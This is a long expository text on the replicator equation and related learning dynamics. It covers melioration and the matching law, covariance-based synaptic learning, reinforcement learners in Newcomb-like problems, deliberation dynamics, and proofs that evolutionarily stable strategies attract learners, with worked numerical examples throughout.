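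*Synaptic theory of Replicator-like melioration* (Loewenstein, 2010) simulated Cross's rule with two options rewarded with probabilities 0.75 and 0.25. At the chosen step size, the replicator equation predicts that the probability of choosing the better option rises from 0.5 to 0.75 in 200 trials, and the average over 1,000 simulated learners followed the predicted curve. In the long run, the equation predicts that the learner chooses only the better option. People and animals typically come to do the same in long experiments with fixed reward probabilities, according to *Operant Matching as a Nash Equilibrium of an Intertemporal Game* (Loewenstein, Prelec and Seung, 2009), although some studies find probability matching instead.

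### Payoffs that change with use

A single learner can settle on a particular mixture only if the payoffs depend on the mixture. The derivation of the replicator equation from Cross's rule allows for this, because it uses only the average payoff of each action at the current probabilities. If these averages are u₁(x) and u₂(x), then

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(u₁(x) − u₂(x)).

An interior rest point is a mix of the two actions at which both have the same payoff. It attracts the learner if the first action has the higher payoff when the learner uses it slightly less often than at the rest point, and the lower payoff when the learner uses it slightly more often.

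Play against copies of itself, which the one-population equation describes, can have this effect. In Hawk-Dove, Hawk loses its lead as the learner and its copies play it more often. (With more actions there are more directions in which the mix can drift, and the general stability proof has to cover all of them.)

No second player is necessary, though. In an example from Loewenstein and colleagues, a predator that has just hunted in one place may find less prey there the next time. In laboratory versions, the payoff of an option depends on the fraction of recent trials in which the subject chose it. If the learner's step size is small enough, this fraction stays close to x, the current probability of choosing that option, and the equation above applies.

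Suppose that option 1 pays 2 − 2x and option 2 always pays 1. (Cross's rule would need half these amounts, which only halves the speed.) Then dx/dt = x(1 − x)(1 − 2x), and the learner settles at x = 1/2, where both options pay 1. It could do better. The average payoff at x is

x(2 − 2x) + (1 − x) = 1 + x − 2x²,

which is highest at x = 1/4, where the learner would earn 1.125. But at that mix option 1 pays 1.5 and option 2 pays only 1, so Cross's rule makes option 1 more likely. The rule doesn't take into account that each use of option 1 reduces what later uses will bring.

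### Melioration and the matching law

The psychologist Richard Herrnstein found in the 1960s that animals tend to divide their choices in proportion to the rewards they get from each option. This is called the matching law, which means that all the options an animal uses give the same average reward per choice, as both options do at x = 1/2 in the example.

Herrnstein and Prelec (1991), in *Melioration*, proposed that people drift toward whichever option currently gives the higher return. Their choices over time can therefore be predictably suboptimal, even by their own preferences. The paper's examples include how often people exercise and how much they save.

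The comparison with the replicator equation comes from the melioration literature. *Synaptic theory of Replicator-like melioration* states melioration theory as exactly that equation, with a learning rate that may vary. An earlier formulation by Vaughan and Herrnstein, quoted in *Melioration Learning in Two-Person Games*, makes the rate of change any increasing function of the difference in returns that is zero when the returns are equal. It has the same interior rest points and moves in the same direction, but it lacks the factor x(1 − x), so an option can grow even if it isn't already in use.

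Loewenstein and colleagues show how matching can be an equilibrium with only one player. They treat each trial as a separate "self" that doesn't know what earlier selves did and cares only about its own reward. The sequence of choices then becomes a game with one player per trial, which always has a Nash equilibrium in which every self uses the same mix. Under very general conditions, that mix satisfies the matching law. The selves are in a kind of prisoner's dilemma. In the example, they would all be better off at x = 1/4, but any one of them could then raise its own expected payoff from 1.125 to 1.5 by choosing option 1. Loewenstein and colleagues don't intend the selves as a literal description of psychology. People do remember and plan, but they may fail to see how their past choices affect their present returns.

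The Nash condition is also stricter than the matching law. When payoffs are fixed, a subject that always chooses the worse option satisfies the law trivially, since it has no return from another option to compare. This behaviour is a rest point of the replicator equation but not a Nash equilibrium, and Loewenstein and colleagues expect that nobody will observe such cases in experiments.

Falling returns to an option don't guarantee an interior limit, because its lead also depends on how the other option's payoff changes. Herrnstein and Prelec suggested a model of addiction in which a drug gives less pleasure per use the more often a person takes it, and abstaining pays more the more often the person abstains. Suppose the drug pays 0.9 − 0.6x and abstaining pays 0.8 − 0.6x, where x is the probability of taking the drug. Then the drug leads by 0.1 at every x. The learner ends up always taking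 it and earning 0.3, although a learner that never took it would earn 0.8.

In other schedules, matching does not reduce the subject's total reward. Many experiments use "baited" options, where an empty option receives a reward with some probability b in each trial and holds it until the subject collects it. If a subject chooses an option with probability x, each choice of it gives a reward with probability b/(x + b(1 − x)). This falls from nearly 1 for a rarely chosen option to b for one chosen every time. If b is 0.4 for one option and 0.1 for the other, the replicator equation leads to choosing the richer one 6/7 of the time. Both options then yield an average of 0.4375 rewards per choice, compared with 0.4 for always choosing the richer one, and no other fixed mix yields more.

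In *Reward expectations direct learning and drive operant matching in Drosophila*, Rajagopalan, Darshan and colleagues (2023) used baited rewards with fruit flies. Each of 18 flies chose repeatedly between two odours, in three blocks of 80 trials with different reward probabilities. Over a block, the ratio of a fly's choices came close to the ratio of the rewards it had received. The flies responded slightly less to the reward ratio than the matching law predicts, a deviation called undermatching that is often seen in other species.

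### Learning from covariance

Loewenstein and Seung (2006), in *Operant matching is a generic outcome of synaptic plasticity*, showed how a brain might arrive at matching. They assumed that connections between neurons change according to the covariance between reward and neural activity, which is the average product of the two when at least one is measured relative to its mean. They proved that matching is the generic outcome of such learning.

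To see why, take the simplest possible activity, a signal that equals 1 when the learner takes action i and 0 otherwise. The average of reward times signal is xᵢuᵢ, and the product of their averages is xᵢū. The covariance is the difference,

xᵢuᵢ − xᵢū = xᵢ(uᵢ − ū),

which is the right side of the replicator equation. It is zero for every action in use only if all of them pay the same.

Real neural activity is only loosely related to the action, but with two options this affects only the speed of learning. *Synaptic theory of Replicator-like melioration* derives the replicator equation for any decision-making network that learns from covariance, when the changes per trial are small. The learning rate depends on the network. In one network, where the first neuron to fire decides the choice, the trial-by-trial rule is exactly Cross's. In others the rate is proportional to a power of x(1 − x),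 so learning slows as x approaches 0 or 1. When the power is 1, the slowdown is the same as in the ordinary policy gradient with two actions. Experiments with people and animals show learning slowing as one option becomes dominant, which counts against the constant rate in Cross's rule. Critics of melioration make the more basic objection that animals can adjust to changed rewards faster than such a gradual process would allow.

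A covariance rule also needs an accurate estimate of an average, and a small error can make the connections grow steadily until they reach their limits. Loewenstein (2008), in *Robustness of Learning That Is Based on Covariance-Driven Synaptic Plasticity*, found that behaviour changes much less than the connections do. The model still matches approximately, and its errors are towards undermatching, like those of real animals.

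Loewenstein and Seung also found a version that maximises reward. It adds up the covariances between the present reward and all past activity, so it accounts for delayed effects. In the example with payoffs 2 − 2x and 1, choosing option 1 instead of option 2 immediately gains 1 − 2x but lowers the payoffs from later uses of option 1 by a total of 2x. The full effect is therefore 1 − 4x, which is zero at the best mix, x = 1/4.

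### When the payoff depends on a prediction

Payoffs can also depend on the learner's policy, meaning its probabilities of choosing each action, because someone has predicted it. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, give the example of a self-driving car that picks a careful or an aggressive style at random each day. Other drivers don't know that day's style, so they treat the car the same either way, and careful driving may look better. But if a type of car becomes known for always driving carefully, other drivers start to cut in front of it. The reward then depends on the car's policy as well as on the action it takes.

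Bell and colleagues formalise two puzzles from decision theory in this way. Their theorems are about learners that estimate the value of each action, but we can put the same payoffs into the replicator equation to see what Cross's rule would do.

In Death in Damascus, Death will come for a man tomorrow, and the man can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo. Death has already chosen a city by predicting where the man will be. The man survives only if they are in different cities. Suppose that survival pays 1 and death 0, that the man stays with probability x, and that Death draws a guess from the same probabilities. Staying then pays 1 − x and fleeing pays x, which gives

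dx/dt = x(1 − x)(1 − 2x).

The learner settles at x = 1/2, which also maximizes its average payoff, 2x(1 − x). Its strategy follows the same equation of motion as in the melioration example, where the learner went past the best mix, so we can't tell from that equation alone whether a learner ends up at a good mix.

In Newcomb's problem, the agent can take an opaque box or take it together with a transparent box that contains $1,000. A predictor has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if the guess was that the agent would take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty. Bell and colleagues use smaller payoffs with the same structure:

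| | Guess: one box | Guess: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes one box | 10 | 0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | 15 | 5 |

Let x be the probability of taking one box, and let the predictor again draw the guess from the agent's mix. One box then pays 10x on average and both boxes pay 5 + 10x. After dividing by 15 to bring the payoffs into range, the equation is

dx/dt = −(1/3)x(1 − x),

and the learner ends up taking both boxes from any mixed start. Its average payoff in the original units is 5 + 5x, so it falls toward 5 as the learner "improves". A learner that always took one box would earn 10. In both puzzles the predictor is mathematically the same as a copy of the learner, and the payoff table above describes a prisoner's dilemma.

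The result reverses if the guess depends on the actual choice instead of the mix. Suppose the predictor is right in 90% of trials, whichever choice the agent makes. Taking one box then pays 9 on average, and taking both pays 6. Divided by 15, these are 0.6 and 0.4, the fixed payoffs at the start of this section, so the learner ends up taking one box. One-boxing pays more on average whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 75% with this table, or above 50.05% with the original dollar amounts. In Death in Damascus, a predictor with fixed accuracy makes both cities equally dangerous, so the learner has no reason to move from any mix.

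Bell and colleagues note that in most versions of Newcomb's problem, the predictor foresees the act itself and the agent cannot randomise unpredictably. They consider their own version more realistic for AI systems, since someone with the source code might know the probabilities of a program's actions but not the outcome of its random draws.

The choice a learner ends up making also depends on what it evaluates. A learner that tried whole policies, keeping each for many trials, would find that its average payoff is 5 + 5x and move toward one-boxing, even when the guess comes from its mix. Bell and colleagues cite earlier studies in which such a learner settles on the policy with the highest expected reward among those it considers.

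### Where value-based learners can settle

Bell and colleagues study learners that keep an estimate, or Q-value, of each action's reward and increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate. They prove that if such a learner's policy converges, and its estimates become accurate when it does, then the limit must be ratifiable, which means that every action the policy uses is a best action given that policy. Otherwise, as in the folk theorem, the learner would discover the better action and move away.

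Against an opponent with the same policy, the ratifiable policies are exactly the symmetric Nash equilibria. If the rewards change continuously with the policy, at least one ratifiable policy exists, but it may not be a good one. In Newcomb's problem, when the predictor samples its guess from the learner's policy, the only ratifiable policy is to take both boxes, so these learners can't converge to the best policy. A learner that stops exploring only has to meet a weaker condition, that the actions it still uses give equal rewards. Every pure policy meets this condition, including one-boxing. Rest points of the replicator equation also only have to meet the weaker condition, so some of them aren't Nash equilibria.

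A learner's policy can fail to converge for reasons that have little to do with the game. An ε-greedy learner takes the action that looks best with probability 1 − ε and otherwise explores, with ε shrinking over time. In Death in Damascus the only ratifiable policy is the even mix, and this learner never mixes evenly, so its policy cannot converge. Its action frequencies might still converge, but then all actions with positive long-run frequency must have the same payoff when the learner uses each of them exclusively. Bell and colleagues also study a variant in which being caught in Aleppo yields 5 instead of 0, out of a possible 10. The ratifiable policy is then to flee with probability 2/3. But always fleeing yields 5 and always staying yields 0, so an ε-greedy learner's frequency of fleeing can't converge to 2/3 either.

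A softmax learner, which chooses actions with probabilities given by the softmax of its Q-values divided by a "temperature", can play a mixed strategy. In simulations of this variant, it reliably reached the two-thirds policy if the temperature fell slowly enough. The replicator equation also leads to this policy, because fleeing has the higher payoff only while its probability is below 2/3.

Slow cooling doesn't always help. Bell and colleagues constructed a problem with three actions in which the even mix is the only ratifiable policy, but a softmax learner close to it learns to mix less evenly. They proved that the learner's policy almost surely doesn't converge. In simulations, ε-greedy learners played rock-paper-scissors against an opponent with the learner's own probabilities, and a loss was ten times as bad as a win was good. The learners swung between the actions in ever longer periods.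 Bell and colleagues suspect that neither the learners' policy nor their action frequencies can converge, but haven't proved it.

### Deliberation as a dynamic process

The philosopher Brian Skyrms used similar dynamics to describe a person who is still deciding. The probabilities are the person's own estimates of what they will choose, and there are no trials or rewards. But if I think I will probably flee to Aleppo, that is evidence that Death has predicted Aleppo, which makes fleeing less attractive.

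In the version Huttegger (2023) presents in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, an act's probability rises when its expected value is higher than the alternative's. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (Khan, 2023) lists the replicator equation among the rules commonly used for this purpose. Here, however, an interior rest point means that the person remains undecided, unless they can let a random device choose for them.

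Two theories of rational choice calculate expected value differently in Newcomb's problem. Causal decision theory uses the overall probability that the million is in the box, because the choice can no longer affect it. Taking both boxes is then better by $1,000 at every stage of deliberation, so deliberation ends with both boxes. Evidential decision theory uses the probability of the million given each act. If this is 0.9 given one box and 0.1 given both, then taking one box is worth $900,000 and taking both is worth $101,000. Deliberation ends with one box if these conditional probabilities stay fixed. Causal decision theory therefore leads to the same choice as learning when the guess comes from the learner's mix, and evidential decision theory leads to the same choice as learning when the guess depends on the act.

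Ellery Eells and Richard Jeffrey argued that a self-aware follower of evidential decision theory would take both boxes after all. On Eells's account, whatever the predictor relies on can influence a rational choice only through the person's beliefs and desires. Once the person knows these, the choice provides no further evidence about what is in the box.

Skyrms showed that deliberation may never get that far. He assumed that the gap between the two conditional probabilities shrinks to zero as the person becomes certain of either act. The advantage of one box over both is $1,000,000 times the gap, minus $1,000, so it disappears when the gap falls to 0.001. For example, let y be the probability of taking both boxes and let the gap be 3.2y(1 − y), which is 0.8 at y = 1/2. Starting from one half, y falls to about 0.0003, an asymptotically stable interior point, and stops there. Only someone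 who starts with y above about 0.9997 ends up certain of taking both boxes. Skyrms described the person who stops near 0.0003 as nearly sure of one-boxing but "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts".

Huttegger objects that a person in this state has stopped thinking too early, since the act still carries evidence about the box. In his model, the two conditional probabilities keep moving toward each other even while the acts are equally attractive. Once the gap is below 0.001, taking both boxes looks better, and deliberation converges to that act. The interior rest point disappears because the payoff difference that sustained it keeps changing.

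David Lewis had already objected to Eells that decision theory should also advise people who don't fully know their own minds. Huttegger replies that he is comparing the best versions of the two theories, and that causal decision theory is demanding too. He accepts a narrower limit, which is that the gap may never close, and people may still take one box, if they believe the predictor knows something about how they decide that they cannot find out.

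Khan tests Huttegger's model on a version of Death in Damascus in which survival adds 10 to the payoff and fleeing to Aleppo subtracts 1. Khan puts a causal deliberator's final probability of fleeing at 0.474, although these payoffs balance at 0.45 if Death is in Aleppo with the same probability that the person flees there. In Huttegger's model, the outcome instead depends on the person's starting beliefs about how likely Death is to be in Aleppo given that the person stays, and given that the person flees. If these two conditional probabilities approach each other at equal speed, their sum stays constant. The person then becomes certain to flee if the sum is below 0.9 and certain to stay if it is above. If the sum doesn't start at 0.9, the beliefs can reach the causal deliberator's mixture only by converging along a different path and at exactly the right speed, which Khan considers forced.

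## Why an interior evolutionarily stable strategy attracts the learner

With two actions, the learner's mix can only move along a line, so the sign of the payoff difference shows whether it approaches an interior equilibrium. With three or more actions, one probability can approach its equilibrium value while another moves away.

Suppose two foragers each choose one of three patches. A forager alone on a patch gets a payoff of 1. Sharing a patch reduces each forager's payoff by 1 on the first patch, 1/2 on the second and 1/4 on the third. Against the mix x, the expected payoffs are 1 − x₁, 1 − x₂/2 and 1 − x₃/4, which are equal at p = (1/7, 2/7, 4/7). A learner that starts by choosing evenly gets 0.67, 0.83 and 0.92 from the three patches, and 0.81 on average. The second patch gives more than the average, so its probability rises from 0.33, moving further above its equilibrium value of 0.29.

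The proof therefore uses a single number to measure how far the whole mix is from p, and shows that learning always lowers that number. Following each probability separately would not prove convergence. The proof applies to the one-population equation, in which the learner plays against copies of itself.

### The equilibrium mix earns more than the current mix

The definition of an ESS compares p with one mutant strategy q at a time. Hofbauer, Schuster and Sigmund (1979), in *A Note on Evolutionary Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics*, replaced it with an equivalent condition on the current mix x. A strategy p is an ESS exactly when

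p·Ax > x·Ax for every mix x that is close to p but not equal to it.

In other words, against opponents who play x, a player would earn more with p than with x.

To get from mutants to this condition, let x = (1 − ε)p + εq be the average mix in a population with a small share ε of mutants. The residents do better than the mutants if p·Ax > q·Ax. Multiply both sides by ε and add (1 − ε)p·Ax to each. The left side becomes p·Ax, and the right side becomes x·Ax. Every x near p is the average of some population of this kind, and the steps also work in reverse. (The share of mutants that p can resist may differ from one q to another, but some positive threshold works for all of them, because payoffs are linear and the set of mixes is closed and bounded.)

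For an interior p, only the second ESS condition, p·Aq > q·Aq, matters, and it must hold for every q other than p. This is the inequality above with q in place of x, so that inequality holds for all other mixes, however far they are from p.

In Hawk-Dove, when the probability of Hawk is 0.2, Hawk earns 0.8 and Dove earns 0.6. The half-and-half mix would therefore earn 0.70, while the learner earns 0.64.

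### Relative entropy falls along every path

The relative entropy from p to x is

D = p₁ ln(p₁/x₁) + ... + pₙ ln(pₙ/xₙ).

It is zero when x equals p and positive otherwise. This follows from the fact that ln z is at most z − 1, with equality only at z = 1:

−D = (sum of pᵢ ln(xᵢ/pᵢ)) ≤ (sum of pᵢ(xᵢ/pᵢ − 1)) = (sum of xᵢ) − (sum of pᵢ) = 0.

If an action that p uses becomes very rare in x, D grows without limit. It isn't a true distance, because the two mixes play different roles. From the half-and-half mix to x = 0.2 it is

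½ ln(0.5/0.2) + ½ ln(0.5/0.8) = 0.223,

while in the other direction it is 0.193.

As the learner moves, p stays fixed and only the terms −pᵢ ln xᵢ change. The rate of change of ln xᵢ is (dxᵢ/dt)/xᵢ, which the replicator equation sets equal to (Ax)ᵢ − x·Ax. Therefore

dD/dt = −(sum of pᵢ((Ax)ᵢ − x·Ax)) = −(p·Ax − x·Ax).

The logarithm suits this equation because its derivative, 1/xᵢ, cancels the factor xᵢ that makes rare actions grow slowly.

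Relative entropy D therefore falls at a rate equal to the payoff advantage of p over the current mix, which is positive when p is an ESS. In Hawk-Dove at x = 0.2, the rate is 0.70 − 0.64 = 0.06. In the patch game, starting from equal probabilities, D is 0.143 and falls at a rate of 0.052, even though the second probability is moving away from its equilibrium value.

We still have to show that D does not level off above zero. For any small positive number c, the set of mixes at which D lies between c and its starting value D(0) is closed and excludes p, so the payoff advantage of p has a positive minimum m on this set. While the learner is in the set, D falls at a rate of at least m, so it drops below c within time D(0)/m and never rises again. Since c can be as small as we like, D goes to zero and x converges to p. Mixes with small D are also close to p, so paths that start near p stay near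 it, and p is asymptotically stable.

The total drop in D over the whole path equals the payoff lost while learning. In Hawk-Dove, a learner that starts at 0.2 begins with D = 0.223 and ends with D = 0. Playing half-and-half against the same sequence of opponents would have earned exactly 0.223 more in total, with time measured in the units of the equation.

Close to an equilibrium, D is approximately half the sum of (xᵢ − pᵢ)²/pᵢ. In Hawk-Dove this is 2(x − 1/2)², and D falls at the rate (2/3)(x − 1/2)², which is a third of D. This proportional rate is twice that of the distance |x − 1/2|, because D is approximately proportional to the square of the distance.

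A Lyapunov function is a quantity that moves in one direction along every path and stops changing only at rest points. Hofbauer, Schuster and Sigmund used the product of the terms xᵢ raised to the power pᵢ, whose logarithm is −D plus a constant. In Hawk-Dove, the product is the square root of x(1 − x), which rises from 0.4 at the start to 0.5 at the equilibrium. *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic* (2009) states that an interior p is an ESS if and only if the relative entropy D is itself a local Lyapunov function. The paper also relates this result to Bayesian inference, where relative entropy measures how much information an observer has gained.

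### Every mixed start, and no other equilibrium

For an interior ESS p, p·Ax > x·Ax holds for every x other than p. D is also finite at any starting point where all actions have positive probability, so the proof works from all such points. Zeeman (1980), in *Population Dynamics from Game Theory*, stated this global result as a theorem and added that there can be no other attracting point.

If the forager starts with zero probability of trying the third patch, D is infinite and stays infinite. The forager then settles at (1/3, 2/3, 0) and gets 2/3, although the third patch would yield 1.

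An interior ESS must also be the game's only symmetric Nash equilibrium. Since p·Ay > y·Ay for every other mix y, p is a better reply to y than y itself, so y can't be an equilibrium. This holds for pure strategies too, so finding a pure symmetric equilibrium is a quick way to rule out an interior ESS. In the coordination game, for example, "always the first action" is an equilibrium, so the half-and-half mix can't be an ESS. Cressman and Apaloo cite a more general theorem by Bishop and Cannings, that the set of actions one ESS uses can't contain the set another ESS uses.

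However, having a unique equilibrium does not guarantee that a learner will converge to it. Hofbauer and Sandholm (2009) point out in *Stable Games and their Dynamics* that most of the games theorists use to illustrate failure to converge have exactly one equilibrium.

### A test on the payoff matrix

We can check the ESS condition without testing every mix separately. Let p be an interior equilibrium and write ξ = x − p for the difference between the two mixes. The entries of ξ sum to zero, because the probabilities in each mix sum to 1. Since all strategies earn the same against p, ξ·Ap is zero, and so

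p·Ax − x·Ax = −ξ·Ax = −ξ·A(p + ξ) = −ξ·Aξ.

The payoff advantage of p is therefore −ξ·Aξ. Every action has positive probability at p, so a small enough step from p in any direction ξ leads to another valid mix. Making ξ longer or shorter doesn't change the sign of ξ·Aξ. Hence an interior equilibrium is an ESS exactly when

ξ·Aξ < 0 for every nonzero ξ whose entries sum to zero.

With two actions, ξ must have the form (s, −s), and

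ξ·Aξ = s²(a₁₁ − a₁₂ − a₂₁ + a₂₂).

The equilibrium is an ESS if the bracket is negative. It is −2/3 in Hawk-Dove and 2 in the coordination game.

The bracket is the sum of a₁₁ − a₂₁ and a₂₂ − a₁₂, each action's payoff lead over the other when the opponent uses that action. If there is a single interior equilibrium, the two leads have the same sign. If both are negative, each action does worse than the other against itself, and the equilibrium attracts every mixed start. If both are positive, the equilibrium repels every path except the one that starts there. If both are zero, the two actions always earn the same and the learner doesn't move on average. In the remaining two-action games, where the leads have opposite signs or only one is zero, no interior equilibrium exists.

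It is important to find the interior equilibrium first, because a negative bracket does not guarantee that one exists. In a prisoner's dilemma where cooperation pays 0.5 against cooperation and 0 against defection, while defection pays 1 against cooperation and 0.25 against defection, the bracket is −0.25. But defection always pays more, so the learner ends up defecting. Hofbauer (2000), in *From Nash and Brown to Maynard Smith*, notes that every game with negative ξ·Aξ has exactly one ESS, which is also the only Nash equilibrium and may lie on the boundary.

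With three actions, put ξ = (s, t, −s − t). The result has the form αs² + βst + γt², which is negative for all nonzero choices of s and t when α is negative and 4αγ is greater than β². In the patch game it is

−(s² + t²/2 + (s + t)²/4),

which is clearly negative, so the learner converges to (1/7, 2/7, 4/7) from every start in which it uses all three patches. Setting one entry of ξ to zero gives the two-action bracket for the other two actions. If the bracket for any pair is zero or positive, the equilibrium isn't an ESS. Passing for every pair is not enough, though, since ξ can also involve all three actions at once.

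Hofbauer notes that the test holds exactly when the average payoff x·Ax is a strictly concave function of the mix, so that a blend of two mixes earns more against itself than the corresponding average of what each earns against itself. The learner need not maximise this average payoff. In Hawk-Dove the average is (2/3)(1 − x²), which is concave but highest when nobody plays Hawk. As the learner goes from 0.2 to the ESS at 0.5, its average payoff falls from 0.64 to 0.5, because each increase in Hawk raises the payoff of the player who makes it but lowers the opponents' payoffs by more.

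### The first proofs

Taylor and Jonker proved in 1978 that paths near an ESS converge to it if the ESS meets a condition they called regularity. Regularity requires that every unused action earn strictly less than the actions in use, and that ξ·Aξ be negative for every nonzero ξ that involves only the actions in use. They linearized the replicator equation near p and showed that the linear approximation converges exponentially. They credited the negativity condition to John Haigh, who had published it in 1975.

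In games with a payoff matrix, an interior ESS is always regular, so Taylor and Jonker's theorem already covered this case. In a remark after the proof, they used another Lyapunov function to show that a regular ESS is globally stable. The 1979 note removed the regularity condition and shortened the proof to a few lines.

What the change adds is on the boundary. Sandholm (2010), in *Local stability under evolutionary game dynamics*, gives an example that amounts to the following game. The first action always pays 1, while the second pays 1 against the first action and 0 against itself. "Always the first action" is an ESS, because the second action ties against it and then does worse against itself, but the tie makes it irregular. If y is the probability of the second action, the replicator equation gives

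dy/dt = −y²(1 − y).

The learner converges slowly, although a linear approximation at y = 0 shows no motion because y² has no linear part. It takes about 92 units of time for y to fall from 0.1 to 0.01, and about 900 more to reach 0.001. Hofbauer, Schuster and Sigmund described both their assumption and their conclusion as slightly weaker than Taylor and Jonker's, since their result does not guarantee exponential convergence.

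They also mentioned that Zeeman already had an unpublished proof. When he published it, Zeeman pointed out that the note's argument had gaps for an ESS on the boundary, and gave a full proof for that case. The argument for an interior ESS was the same in both papers.

### Common-interest games

In some games, both players always receive the same payoff. The matrix is then symmetric, with aᵢⱼ = aⱼᵢ. The patch game is an example, because two foragers who meet on a patch lose the same amount. For these games the average payoff does rise during learning. Since A is symmetric,

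d(x·Ax)/dt = 2(dx/dt)·Ax = 2 × (sum of xᵢ((Ax)ᵢ − x·Ax)²).

The sum is the variance of the payoffs across actions, so it is positive until every action in use earns the same payoff. In the patch game, the average payoff rises from 0.81 at the even mix to 0.86 at the equilibrium.

The mathematics comes from population genetics, where aᵢⱼ is the fitness of an individual that carries gene variants i and j. Hofbauer notes that R. A. Fisher's basic genetic model is equivalent to the replicator equation for such a matrix, and that biologists often call the rise in average fitness the fundamental theorem of natural selection. In this model, two variants persist together if individuals with one copy of each are fitter than those with two copies of either.

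At an interior equilibrium p of a common-interest game,

x·Ax = p·Ap + 2ξ·Ap + ξ·Aξ = p·Ap + ξ·Aξ,

because ξ·Ap is zero. The number in the ESS test is now the difference between the average payoff at x and the average payoff at p. If it is always negative, p is the unique maximum of the average payoff and attracts every path that starts with all actions in use. If it is positive in some direction, a small step in that direction takes the learner to a higher average payoff than p offers. The average can't fall afterwards, so the learner never returns to p. Hofbauer and Sigmund state the general result, which also covers equilibria on the boundary: in these games p is an ESS exactly when it is asymptotically stable, and exactly when it is a strict local maximum of the average payoff.

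The coordination game is also a common-interest game. Its average payoff, x² + (1 − x)², is lowest at the interior equilibrium, so learning moves away from it. Learning does not always reach the best outcome, however. Suppose matching on the first action gives a payoff of 1 and matching on the second gives 1/2. The interior equilibrium is then at x = 1/3, and a learner that starts below it ends up with the second action and half the maximum payoff.

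Even when p maximises the average payoff, it does so only if both players must use the same mix. Suppose two players each earn 1 if they choose different actions and 0 if they choose the same one. The learner converges to the half-and-half mix and earns 1/2 on average, which is the most that two players can earn if they use the same mix and choose independently. Two players with different roles could choose different actions every time and always earn 1 each.

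### Stable games

The proof hardly uses the fact that payoffs come from a matrix. Let F(x) be the list of payoffs when the population's mix is x, where each payoff may depend on x in any continuous way. Hofbauer and Sandholm call a game stable if

(y − x)·(F(y) − F(x)) ≤ 0 for all mixes x and y,

and strictly stable if the left side is negative whenever the mixes differ. For a payoff matrix, F(x) = Ax, and the left side is ξ·Aξ with ξ = y − x. Recent papers often call these games contractive, among them *Convergence of Payoff-Based Higher-Order Replicator Dynamics in Contractive Games* (2026), which studies more elaborate learning rules in them.

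The condition requires that when a few players switch from action i to action j, the payoff of j minus the payoff of i does not increase. Hofbauer and Sandholm call this property "self-defeating externalities".

Traffic is one example. Suppose each driver chooses one of several separate roads, and each road becomes slower as more drivers use it. When the traffic pattern changes, every road that gains drivers becomes slower and every road that loses them becomes faster, so each term in the product above is negative or zero, whatever the exact relation between traffic and speed. The war of attrition also belongs to this class. Two players choose how long to wait for a prize, and waiting lowers both players' payoffs until one gives up.

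To extend the relative-entropy proof, let p be any Nash equilibrium of a strictly stable game. The payoff advantage of p is

(p − x)·F(x) = (p − x)·(F(x) − F(p)) + (p − x)·F(p).

The first term on the right is positive by strict stability, and the second is at least zero because p is an equilibrium. Relative entropy therefore falls at every x other than p. So p is the only equilibrium, and every path with all actions in use converges to it, even if p lies on the boundary.

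If the game is stable but not strictly so, it may have many equilibria. Hofbauer and Sandholm show that these form a convex set, so any mixture of two equilibria is also an equilibrium. Symmetric zero-sum games are stable in this weaker sense because ξ·Aξ is zero for every ξ. If p is an interior equilibrium of such a game, its payoff advantage is zero everywhere, so relative entropy stays constant and the learner neither approaches p nor moves away from it.

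Researchers use the class of stable games, as defined by Hofbauer and Sandholm, to establish stability without solving the equations of motion. *Heterogeneous responsiveness to environmental stimuli* (2025) studies a game for several players that has one symmetric equilibrium. It shows that the game belongs to this class and concludes that the equilibrium is asymptotically stable under many kinds of adjustment, including the replicator equation.

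A game between two separate learners can never be strictly stable if each population's payoffs depend only on what the other population does. For small changes z in the first population and w in the second, every term in the stability condition contains one factor from z and one from w, so reversing the sign of z reverses the sign of the whole expression. A stable game requires the expression to be at most zero in both cases, so it must be exactly zero. The convergence proof for a learner that meets copies of itself therefore does not carry over to two separate learners.

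### Populations whose members use mixed strategies

The replicator equation can also describe a population whose members use fixed mixed strategies, with successful types becoming more common. In Hawk-Dove, some members might play Hawk with probability 0.4 and the others with probability 0.9. If the two types start in equal numbers, the average probability of Hawk is 0.65. Dove then has a higher payoff than Hawk, so the 0.4 type grows until it makes up 80% of the population, which brings the average to 0.5.

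This works for any set of types from which one can make up an interior ESS. Let type k use the mix q(k) and have the share sₖ, and let m be the average mix. A type's share grows at the rate (q(k) − m)·Am. Now choose positive weights wₖ for which the weighted average of the q(k) is p. The relative entropy from w to the shares s changes at the rate

−(sum of wₖ(q(k) − m)·Am) = −(p·Am − m·Am),

which is negative as long as m differs from p. The average mix therefore converges to p. With more than two types, different shares can produce the same average, and the final shares can depend on the starting ones.

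Ross Cressman called a strategy p strongly stable if the average mix converges to p whenever it starts close enough to p and some combination of the types present averages to p. In the early 1990s he proved that a strategy is strongly stable if and only if it is an ESS, whether it lies in the interior or on the boundary. So if a rest point attracts under the ordinary replicator equation but is not an ESS, it fails to attract the average mix in this stronger sense for some set of types.

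### Other ways of adjusting

Cross's rule and proportional imitation lead to the replicator equation, but many plausible rules do not. Hofbauer's 2000 paper examined three others, each corresponding to one of John Nash's proofs that every game has an equilibrium.

Under the best-response dynamic, a small fraction of the population at a time switches to the action with the highest current payoff. An interior ESS attracts every path, and the population reaches it in finite time along the piecewise straight paths that Hofbauer considers. In Hawk-Dove, if the probability of Hawk starts at 0.2, it follows dx/dt = 1 − x until it reaches one half after ln 1.6, or about 0.47, units of time. The two actions then have equal payoffs and the probability stays at one half, whereas under the replicator equation it would approach one half but never reach it.

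In the smoothed version, players usually choose the best action but sometimes choose others, and small payoff differences affect them less than large ones. The population then converges to a mix that usually differs slightly from the ESS and approaches it as the noise disappears. Hofbauer adds a partial converse based on work by Ed Hopkins. If an isolated interior equilibrium has stable mixes close to it for every admissible form of noise, then ξ·Aξ is never positive, so the equilibrium is at least close to being an ESS.

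Under the third rule, the Brown-von Neumann-Nash dynamic, players switch to actions with above-average payoffs, at a rate proportional to the excess. Unlike the replicator equation, this rule can bring back an action that nobody uses. In an all-Dove population, Hawk's payoff exceeds the average by 1/3, so Hawk's share starts to grow at a rate of 1/3. An interior ESS again attracts every path, now including those that start with some actions missing.

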